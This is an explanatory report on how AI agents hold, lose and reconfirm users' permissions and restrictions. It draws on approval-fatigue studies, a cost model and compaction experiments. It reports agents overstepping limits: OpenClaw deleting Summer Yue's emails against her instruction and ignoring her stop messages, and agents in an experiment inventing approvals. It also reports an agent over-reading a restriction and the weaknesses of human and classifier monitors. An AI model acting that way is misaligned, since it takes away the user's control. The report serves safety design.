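A Codex rule can include a written reason, which the program may show when it asks for approval or blocks a command. A reason would help people notice stale restrictions. If the shop owner's rule said "check emails because the sale prices keep changing", anyone reading it after the sale could see that it was probably no longer needed. But the fields OpenAI lists for a rule don't include an expiry date, so neither a permission nor a ban ends by itself.

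### What the companies tell their models

Settings can't cover every approval, so both companies also publish general guidelines for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should look harder at requests to unlock a behaviour than at requests to be more careful. If a business that deploys Claude gives it two conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one.

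Claude may follow some restrictions without knowing who wrote them. In the constitution's example, a business has allowed Claude to swear, but the user's part of the conversation includes an instruction not to, supposedly from the business. Claude can stop swearing, because it would do so even if the request came from the user.

This reasoning works for swearing because stopping harms nobody. But a forged message telling the shop's agent to stop all payments could leave eight employees without wages. If agents obeyed every unverified restriction, anyone who could send them a message could shut down a business. Under Rav Huna's rule, people can't gain that kind of advantage merely by raising doubts.

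Under the constitution, Claude should also treat an approval relayed by another AI agent as a report that someone approved, if that agent couldn't have given the approval itself. An approval can't come to authorize more as agents pass it down a chain. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irrevocable. So if a subagent writes "the owner has approved the new account", the shop's agent should find the owner's own message or ask her before sending $1,900.

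The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model that works autonomously to have an agreed scope, which sets out the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer or something equivalent. When the time runs out, the model must stop causing side effects unless an authorised user explicitly renews the scope, so permissions need periodic reconfirmation. Codex's saved rules fit poorly with this requirement because they have no such timer, although the two could coexist if the scope for a whole job expired while the rule for one command remained.

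The Model Spec also prohibits a model from giving another agent a wider scope than its own. By default, text from tools and other agents has no authority, so an approval relayed through them is only information for the model to weigh.

The Model Spec treats permissions and restrictions more alike when it comes to replacing old instructions. Either can be displaced by a later instruction from someone with the same authority that contradicts it or makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context. But suppose the owner says in week seven, "Thank everyone who bought something." She has asked for an email but hasn't said that she no longer wants to read it first. The agent can follow both instructions by writing the email and showing it to her, so it has no reason to treat the restriction as replaced.

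### When a restriction does the damage

An outdated restriction causes little trouble only if the agent asks whether it still applies. Suppose the owner also told the agent to change nothing on the shop's website until the spring sale was over. The sale ends, she forgets about the freeze, and a month later the website's supplier releases a fix for a flaw that exposes customers' addresses. If the agent leaves the site alone and says nothing, the flaw remains and the owner never learns that her instruction is the reason.

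The agent still shouldn't lift the freeze by itself, because the owner might have extended the sale or left the old prices up for late orders. It should tell her that a security fix is waiting, that the freeze appears to be out of date, and that customers' addresses are at risk until she answers. Obeying the freeze without telling her this would be careless toward the customers.

Some agents can't ask the user whether a restriction still applies. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that background subagents in Claude Code can't show the user a permission prompt. Actions that would have prompted the user are refused instead, although unresolved cases can go to a coordinating agent. For these subagents, a restriction that should have ended may make the whole job fail.

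Claude Code's auto mode has a partial remedy. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the program goes back to asking the user, who can approve the action. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work. This helps when a restriction repeatedly blocks the agent, but the website freeze might block only one important update and never reach either limit.

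Safety warnings are a harder case. Suppose the supplier recalls a kettle because it can catch fire. The agent has the email address of everyone who bought one, but the owner is on a ten-hour flight and has not withdrawn her instruction not to email any customer until she has approved the text.

Under her instruction, the agent can still message her, alert the bookkeeper, and prepare a warning for her to approve as soon as she lands. An agent that read "email no customer" as "contact nobody" would lose valuable hours because of a restriction she never imposed. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had made this kind of mistake, reading a messaging restriction too broadly. The same mistake can also lead an agent to act when it should have left things alone. It might switch off the shop's automatic order confirmations, for example, because they are emails to customers.

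If nobody answers, there is a serious case for sending the warning. The owner presumably wanted to avoid an embarrassing advertisement, and she probably didn't want customers to keep using a dangerous kettle during her flight. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* allows a human agent who can't reach the principal when something unforeseen happens to do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss to her. But this authority covers situations that her instructions don't address, and "email no customer" arguably addresses this one.

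The argument against letting an agent break restrictions in emergencies is that it gives the agent a reason to find emergencies. Outsiders can also invent them. A rival could forge a recall notice to get the agent to frighten every customer on the list. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency for much the same reason. It also says that Claude should give users basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has said. That protects users, but it doesn't settle whether the shop's agent may write to hundreds of people who aren't talking to it.

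The owner could avoid most of this dilemma by writing an exception when she imposes the restriction. She might let the agent send a short factual warning if the recall appears on the safety regulator's website and she hasn't replied within an hour, or name someone who can approve emails while she is away. The agent would then follow her decision about emergencies instead of having to make its own.

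Review dates would help with the website freeze, as long as the freeze doesn't end automatically when the date arrives. On that date, the agent should ask whether she still wants the freeze, remind her why she imposed it, and leave the website alone until she replies.

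## What asking again achieves and how often it pays

When the agent asks the shop owner whether it should keep paying the supplier, she will probably say yes. Her answer is useful only if she thought about the supplier first. If she tapped the button while serving a customer, the agent has learned nothing about her wishes, but its record now includes a new approval, and anyone who relies on the record will trust it more than they should. Periodic reconfirmation and the change-triggered check both depend on her considering the question before she answers.

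### How people answer repeated prompts

Coding agents provide the best figures, because their users may see dozens of permission prompts in a day. According to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for approval.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are routine and a careful user might approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

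Only 143 people (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

These figures are rough. Anthropic published them to justify making auto mode the default, and a low score for people helped its case. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps by clicking faster, in which case the drop from 17% to 5% exaggerates the effect of repetition.

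For standing permissions, the study's biggest limitation is that it tested whether people could spot danger, while the shop owner has to notice that her own earlier permission is out of date. The 13.6% is therefore a stand-in for a figure that the study did not measure. Noticing an outdated permission may be easier, since she needs no expertise to know that she has fallen out with a supplier. It may also be harder, because a destructive command looks alarming to anyone who reads it, whereas an unwanted $400 payment looks just like the forty before it that she did want.

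Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee, who sometimes turned the prompts off, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of the 107 said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they had not expected. If those answers are accurate, people can still give some attention to a question that stands out.

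Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". Fatigue also leads people to turn prompts off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal program had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about coding agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

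Bank customers who got tired of logging in every 90 days often stopped using the service, but people who get tired of an agent's prompts tend to turn off the prompts and keep using the agent. So an agent that asks too often about a narrow permission may end up with a much broader one.

People also seem to treat "ask me first" as safer than it is. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the person had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions an AI reviewer passed on to them. The third group began by setting a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such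 as spending money.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, while the people who decided every action approved 40.3% of the same seven actions. Yan can't say why, though people in the third group may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk. The comparison isn't exact, because they saw only the unrequested actions they had chosen to be asked about. Participants also had nothing real at stake. Still, an owner who tells her agent to ask before each payment has only postponed the decision, and she may make it less carefully when it comes.

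### Predicting the answer instead

If people answer poorly when software asks often, the software could try to predict their answers. Researchers tried this first on phones. By 2016, Android asked users the first time an app requested something sensitive, such as their location, and applied the answer to every later request. This is presumed continuation for both permissions and refusals.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tested how well a person's first answer to a permission request matches her later ones. They recorded app activity on 131 people's phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, they asked each person whether she would have allowed a request that an app had just made. Apps requested sensitive data roughly every six seconds, so nobody could have approved each request.

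First answers predicted later ones with a median accuracy of about 84%. Just over half of the users allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and for them the accuracy was about 93%. It was only about 64% for the others, who decided according to the circumstances. In the median case, 6.6% of decisions gave an app data that the user wanted to withhold, and 5.0% withheld data that she wanted to share.

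Much of the disagreement behind the 64% depended on whether the app was visible at the time, so the figure does not measure how quickly people change their minds. Someone might want a map app to know where she is while she is looking at it, but not while it runs in the background. Those are two different uses, and the first answer went wrong because the phone applied it to both, not because time had passed.

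The study also found that asking again when an app moved between the foreground and the background would have raised prompts from about 12 per person to about 16 without improving accuracy. Wijesekera and colleagues did better with a classifier that learned from people's earlier answers and from habits such as how they locked their phones. It decided for the user when it was confident and asked when it wasn't. It predicted users' decisions correctly 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as the first-answer method.

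Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which of their data it could share for tasks such as booking travel. Participants could answer always, just this once, not this time, or never. A language model predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from recommendations based on people who had decided similarly.

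The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse and refused 14.8% of those they wanted to allow. When Wu and colleagues counted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the other 74.1%. For payment details, the predictor was right only 59.1% of the time and refused most of the requests that people would have allowed.

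Error rates in real use are probably higher than these, because Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, which left out every case where the person wanted to decide again next time. Each participant also made all the decisions in one session of about 18 minutes, so their preferences had no time to change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can shift with circumstances, for example when someone stops trusting a company.

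The shop's agent needs to detect that kind of shift, and past approvals are a poor guide to it. If the owner has approved forty payments in a row, a predictor will predict that she'll approve the next one, even on the day after she falls out with the supplier. Its overall accuracy would hide this failure. If her permission were out of date for 1% of payments, a program that always predicted she still wanted the payment made would be right 99% of the time and would miss every change.

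Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the person may be approving only because they are tired. Predicting the person's answers is more useful for choosing which questions to ask. If an agent isn't sure how the owner would answer about a particular invoice, it has a good reason to ask her.

### How often a question pays for itself

Every question takes some of the owner's time, but the longer the agent goes without asking, the more unwanted payments can build up. A simple model can give the interval that balances the two. This report introduces the model, and its numbers for the shop are assumed, not measured.

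Suppose the shop has grown, and the agent now pays four invoices a day under a standing permission. The model uses five quantities:

- **r** is how often the owner's wishes change, per day.
- **a** is how many times a day the agent acts.
- **L** is the loss from one act that she no longer wants.
- **c** is what it costs her to answer one question.
- **T** is the number of days between questions.

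Asking every T days costs c/T per day. If her wishes change at a random moment, the next question is on average T/2 days away. Until then, the agent makes a·T/2 unwanted payments, which cost her a·L·T/2. Her wishes change r times a day, so:

daily cost ≈ c/T + r·a·L·T/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of questions but increases the cost of mistakes. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

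best T = √(2c / (r·a·L))

Shops can use a similar square-root formula to decide how much stock to order at a time, with the cost of placing an order replacing the burden of asking a question.

Suppose c is $1, a is 4 and r is 0.005, so the owner's wishes change about once every 200 days. The loss L is usually much smaller than the invoice. If she owes the supplier the money anyway but would rather have paid later, L might be $1 for the nuisance. If getting a refund takes her half an hour, L might be $25. If the money goes to a fraudster and the bank can't recover it, L could be the full $2,500.

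| Loss from one unwanted payment | Best time between questions | What that means in practice | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 days | Ask once every 40 payments | $0.20 |
| $25 | 2 days | Ask once every 8 payments | $1.00 |
| $2,500 | 0.2 days | Ask before every payment | $4.00 |

In the last row, 0.2 days is less than the average time between payments, so the agent would ask before each one. The only burden would then be four questions a day, since a fully attentive owner would stop every unwanted payment.

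The square root means an owner doesn't need accurate estimates. If her wishes change four times as often as she thinks, the best interval is only half as long as the one she calculated. Small errors in the interval also cost little. With a $25 loss, asking every four days instead of every two raises the daily cost from $1.00 to $1.25.

Asking before every payment is worthwhile when the chance that the owner has changed her mind since the last one, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the cost of a question. With four payments a day, that chance is about 0.125%, so if a question costs $1, the loss must be more than $800. With one invoice a week, the chance is about 3.5%, so the loss need only be more than about $29. An agent that acts rarely should ask about a larger share of its actions because more may have changed since the last one. It still needn't ask about every weekly invoice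 over $29, since paying a genuine debt usually costs the owner far less than the full amount.

The $1 figure is based on her thinking about her answer. At $30 an hour, it covers two minutes, which is long enough to open an invoice and remember whether the goods arrived. In Yan's simulation, the people who decided all 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each, which would cost about 7 cents at the same rate.

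*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a related model for scheduling a user's checks on an agent during tasks with many steps. The model counts only time, including the time to check the agent's work, trace its first mistake and redo everything that followed. A study of 48 people supervising simulated agents compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's schedule, and 39 participants preferred to check along the way.

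Their model is about the agent's mistakes, but the shop's agent may do everything correctly and still act against the owner's present wishes. The model also assumes that anyone who checks will notice a problem. That was nearly true in a small early study, where people who examined the agents' work closely missed an error in only 5 of 40 trials, but it was plainly untrue of Anthropic's testers.

### When the owner doesn't look

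The shop's formula also assumes that every question reveals any change that has occurred. Suppose instead that a question reveals a change only with probability q. The first question after a change still comes, on average, T/2 days later. But the owner may approve it without noticing, and each time she does, the payments continue for another T days. On average she misses 1/q − 1 questions before she catches the change, so the average delay is:

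T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

Putting this in place of T/2 gives:

daily cost ≈ c/T + r·a·L·T(1/q − 1/2)

best T = √(c / (r·a·L·(1/q − 1/2)))

If q is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, unwanted payments continue for nearly seven intervals on average instead of half an interval. For a $25 loss, the best interval falls from two days to about 0.54 days, and the daily cost rises from $1.00 to about $3.70. If the agent kept asking every two days, the daily cost would be about $7.35.

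So under the formula, the agent should ask almost four times as often when the owner pays little attention. The formula is still too optimistic, because it assumes that her attention stays the same however often the agent asks. At one question every 0.54 days, she would reach her fiftieth in about four weeks. If by then she caught only 5% of changes, the daily cost would be about $7.10, and the formula would call for a question every 0.32 days, which would tire her even more. Her attention may not fall that far, because she would have hours to recover between questions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw their prompts in a single session.

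Whether extra questions help depends on how quickly attention falls. If the agent halves the interval between questions and q falls by less than half, the agent will usually learn of a change sooner. If q also halves, unwanted payments last at least as long as before, even though she answers twice as many questions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar limit in a simulation that assumed reviewers tire. Asking them about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking about some.

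The formula also leaves out other benefits of asking, such as that agents that consult their users tend to overstep less. And it assumes that only a question could stop the payments, though the owner might spot them on her bank statement. Suppose she would notice them by herself after D days on average. Then at any given moment there is a chance of about r·D that unwanted payments are under way, and without a question they would continue for about D more days. An occasional question is therefore worth about q·r·a·L·D².

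With a $25 loss and q at 13.6%, this exceeds the $1 cost of the question only if she would take about four days or more to notice. With full attention, the threshold falls to about a day and a half. An owner who checks her bank account once a month could therefore benefit from questions even if she answers most of them badly, but they add little for one who reads the payment log every morning.

### Better questions

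Getting the owner to look properly saves more than asking her more often. These figures again assume four payments a day and a $25 loss:

| How the owner answers | Cost of a question | Best time between questions | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 13.6% of changes | $1 | 0.54 days | $3.70 |
| Catches half | $1 | 1.2 days | $1.73 |
| Catches half, but takes twice as long | $2 | 1.6 days | $2.45 |
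| Catches every change | $1 | 2 days | $1.00 |

A question can take her twice as long and still save money if it gets her to catch half the changes.

Quick prompts cost about 7 cents each, and showing her one before each of the four daily payments would cost about 26 cents a day. If she caught 13.6% of changes, the total daily cost would be about $1.06, almost as low as with a perfectly attentive check every two days. But that is 28 prompts a week, and if her attention dropped so that she caught only 5% of changes, the total would rise to about $2.64.

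Research on prompts supports having the agent tell the owner what has changed when it asks again. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. It also cites earlier research showing that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they look like boilerplate. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

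A renewal question for the supplier's invoices could read: "Since March I have paid this supplier $9,400 in 13 payments. You have since hired a bookkeeper. Should I keep paying, send the invoices to the bookkeeper, or stop?" This is harder for her to answer by reflex than "Renew permission?", and she can choose the bookkeeper or stopping as easily as she can choose to continue.

The agent could also ask whenever it notices a relevant change, and use periodic questions to catch the changes it misses. Suppose it noticed three-quarters of the changes and the owner read those questions properly. In the $25 case, even if she caught only 13.6% of the remaining changes at each periodic question, the daily cost would fall from $3.70 to about $1.85, and the agent could ask periodic questions half as often. One false alarm a week would add about 14 cents a day. The three-quarters figure is a guess,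 and the changes the agent missed would often be private, such as a quarrel over the phone.

The much higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that asking about a whole plan may also work better than asking about each step. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, so the rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch. But it is relevant to renewing a permission, because there the agent also needs to know what the user prefers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with a single decision about a plan. Devin asks the user to approve its plan and then the finished code.

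The shop's agent could do something similar by showing the owner one list of the coming week's 28 payments. She would see the total and might notice a supplier she had meant to drop. But with an "approve all" button, she could approve one bad payment along with 27 good ones. The agent could reduce that risk by putting new accounts and unusual amounts at the top and asking about them separately.

Asking fewer questions is not enough to make people read them. In Yan's study, the people who set standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, and still approved more of the unrequested actions. Yan suggests that software should help people settle more decisions in advance. For example, after someone approves several payments to the same recipient, it could offer to allow that recipient permanently while still asking about new ones.

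That suggestion conflicts somewhat with Salerno and colleagues' warning about repeated approvals. If the owner approved those payments without looking, the offer could turn a few careless clicks into a permanent permission. The offer, like a renewal, belongs on a separate settings page, not at the end of another prompt.

For actions the user can reverse, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The owner would then not have to do anything if she was content with a payment. But the agent would still be presuming that its permission continues, and the last-minute warning protects her only if she sees it. The countdown would suit a transfer the bank can recall much better than one it can't.

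The agent also needs to know what a refusal means. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the owner refuses Thursday's payment, she may be withholding money over a damaged delivery, or she may want the agent to stop paying this supplier altogether. With separate buttons for "not this one" and "stop paying them", the agent wouldn't have to guess which she meant or ask her the same question next week.

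A developer can measure q instead of borrowing it from a study of coding commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. With the owner's agreement, the shop's software could occasionally put a payment to a supplier she dropped last year on the weekly list, and block it from ever going out. That would test whether she notices a permission she no longer wants to give. If she approved the payment three times in a row, the developer would have good reason to shorten the list or send it to the bookkeeper, and little reason to send it more often.

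## Whether an agent still has the terms it was given

In the first week, the shop owner told her agent not to email any customer until she had approved the text. All three rules assume that the agent still has the permission and its limits available when it acts. However long the restriction was meant to last, an agent that has lost it can't presume that it continues. Nor will the agent ask her to renew it or notice when the reason for it has gone.

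Compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a short summary, is the best-documented way for an agent to lose them.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who described it on X on 23 February 2026. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check another inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails.

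Her screenshots include a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the programs. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of emails.

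Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, in which case those weeks showed only how the agent behaved while it still had the instruction.

Compaction probably explains why the deletions began, but it can't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop, because she sent those messages after it had lost the first instruction. Readers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". Yue's messages contained other words too, so they may not have triggered it.

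Yue herself had doubts about her explanation. Before the incident, she had removed all the instructions to be proactive that she could find, and she wondered whether she had missed one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because she had just restated the instruction in her question.

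### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the case. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, a mailbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. The user sent a message asking for suggestions and telling the agent not to act until instructed. The software did not block deletions, so that instruction was the only safeguard.

Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), the model summarised it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A script then prompted the agent to keep going but never sent approval for a deletion. Wang and colleagues made 20 summaries and continued from each five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Continue" or "Go on".

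The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. These rates are less precise than the number of sessions suggests, because the sessions came from only 20 summaries. But the difference is large, and it supports Yue's account of how the deletions could have started.

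Wang and colleagues then repeated the sessions from the same summaries but restated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote something resembling an approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### How much a summary loses

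To measure the problem more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 instructions, such as not to send emails on the user's behalf. They inserted the instructions one at a time at the start of a long conversation and checked whether each was still in the conversation's summary. The summaries were on average less than 1% as long as the conversations.

The table gives the percentage of instructions that survived. The "general" prompt, from Anthropic, is a request for anything that would help the agent continue. The "structured" prompt, used by OpenClaw, has a heading for constraints and preferences.

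| What shortened the conversation | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, a small model that deletes words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
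| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The 17% average combines very different systems. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the group, averaged about 50%, and the others averaged about 6%. GPT-5.4-mini also worked with conversations more than twice as long as theirs. The 17% therefore mostly reflects small or open-weight models, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the best agents on sale.

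The chat results may also be too pessimistic, because Wang and colleagues built each long chat by joining an average of more than a hundred separate conversations. They chose conversations on similar topics, but the combined chat was probably still less coherent than a real chat of that length, which may have made an early instruction easier to drop.

They also tested 126 restrictions that people had written in real requests to change software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. In a two-choice test, though, the model still chose the permitted action at least 80% of the time after compaction, presumably because it would have followed many of these restrictions without being told.

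Older instructions were much more likely to be lost. In the tool-use conversations, gpt-oss-120b with the structured prompt kept 36% of instructions from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Users usually state standing restrictions early, where they are most likely to be lost. Calling an instruction important helped, as did repeating it up to about ten times, but neither ensured that it was kept.

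One of the 15 instructions told the agent to run commands without asking for confirmation, which is in effect a standing permission. If an agent loses this permission, the user will notice straight away because it will start asking needless questions. If it loses a restriction, the user may not notice until it has done something the restriction prohibited, such as sending an email.

### Stronger models and repeated compaction

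*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models on long programming jobs. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program that it could run but whose code it couldn't read. The task had three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original version. The agent received these rules once, in the first message.

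On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary was based on the previous one, so a rule that had been dropped could not return.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 summaries were missing 0.51 rules on average, GPT-5.4 summaries 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex summaries 2.73. All three rules were missing from 80% of the GPT-5.3-Codex summaries, but never from a Claude summary. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude ran at its highest reasoning setting and the OpenAI models at a medium one. The OpenAI models also went through more compactions per run, so more of their summaries came late, when rules had already gone. Even so, both were missing more than one rule on average after the first compaction. (Salle and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it rarely filled enough of its context to need compaction.)

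They then looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, with 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary kept 81% of them. That is far more than Wang and colleagues' 17%, partly because many of the instructions described the product the user wanted, and summaries nearly always kept those.

Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work (such as pausing for review between stages), and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The last figure is the most realistic estimate in either study of how likely a coding agent is to lose a user's instruction not to touch something in each compaction, though it comes from few examples. A second AI judge found more losses overall (24.5% instead of 19%) but the same broad pattern.

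If every compaction carried the same risk, a restriction would have about a 40% chance of surviving two and a 25% chance of surviving three. In the programming benchmark, however, losses seemed to slow down after the first compaction. About a third of the rules survived by the tenth, whereas almost all would have disappeared at a constant rate.

### Why the task survives and the rule doesn't

Like Wang and colleagues, Salle and colleagues think models write summaries to keep the task going, and the task can continue without the rules. The summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but the models still left many out.

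A coding agent can also recover the goal much more easily than the rule. If the summary leaves out half the features a user requested, the agent can open its files, see what it has built and work out what remains. But the files don't show that the user wanted to review each stage or keep one folder unchanged, unless somebody wrote it there. Likewise, the shop's agent can find the supplier's invoices and the list of sale customers, but the owner's wish to see every email before it was sent existed only in the conversation.

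This makes the loss hard for a developer to detect. When Salle and colleagues varied how soon compaction happened, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same on their tasks regardless of the timing. A developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that compaction was harmless. The researchers also saved the full conversation to a file the agent could consult, which didn't improve the scores. Such a file could still hold the missing rule, but an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to look for it.

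### When a missing restriction looks like permission

If the shop's agent has a summary that mentions the thank-you note but not the instruction to wait, sending the note is the obvious next step. The agent can't distinguish this situation from one in which the owner never imposed the restriction or has since lifted it. It can therefore break her instruction unintentionally, even if it would have obeyed had the summary included it.

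In the inbox experiment, some summaries also changed the task. Yue's counterpart had asked for suggestions, but in one session the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. Besides losing a restriction, the agent had apparently gained a permission that nobody had given. This may be why restating the instruction didn't stop every deletion, since the agent then had both an instruction to wait and a summary that described its job as deleting emails.

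A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. Salle and colleagues counted how often an agent broke one of the anti-cheating rules between one compaction and the next. The agent broke the rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones, which could also be due to chance.

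The results are easier to reconcile if the danger of losing a rule depends on the task. A programmer's agent can rebuild a program without going online, so it may never have reason to break the missing rule. When an agent is suggesting which emails to delete, only the restriction keeps it from deleting them. The shop owner's agent is in a similar position, because it has written the email and has the addresses, and only the restriction keeps it from sending it. Agents also sometimes break rules that they still have, so compaction is not the only cause of violations.

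### Rules outside the conversation

The most dependable remedy is to store the terms outside the conversation. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that a boundary stated in the chat, such as not to push code until they have reviewed it, may be lost if compaction removes the message. For a lasting guarantee, it recommends a saved rule. An "ask" rule makes the program prompt the user before every matching action, and a "deny" rule blocks the action regardless of what the user has said in the chat.

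The warning also applies to the classifier, the second AI model that reviews actions in auto mode. The classifier and the agent both rely on the user's message for a boundary, so both can lose it when compaction removes that message, which makes the classifier a poor backup.

Saved rules also have drawbacks. The user has to know that they exist and set them up before anything goes wrong. They work well for actions that a program can recognise, such as sending an email, but not for an instruction like "don't sound pushy". An ask rule produces a prompt every time it applies, and people stop reading prompts when they see too many. A rule that compaction can't remove will outlast the reason for it unless somebody reviews it, as with the owner's forgotten website freeze.

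A memory file can help preserve an instruction, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic lets users put instructions in a project file that both the agent and the classifier read. After Yue's incident, her agent said it had saved her instruction in its memory as a hard rule, and Tom's Hardware notes that material in OpenClaw's memory file effectively survives compaction. However, OpenClaw can edit that file. The agent also recorded a broader rule than the one it had broken. Yue had told it to wait before acting on one inbox, but it now promised to show a plan and get approval before executing anything.

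Developers can often make a restriction unnecessary by not giving the agent the access it would need to break it. An agent with read-only access to Yue's inbox could still have made the suggestions she wanted. If it had then forgotten her instruction and tried to delete something, it would have failed and had to ask. The shop owner could likewise let the agent write drafts but not send them. This adds a step each time she wants something sent, which is a small burden for a monthly newsletter but tiresome for fifty order queries a day.

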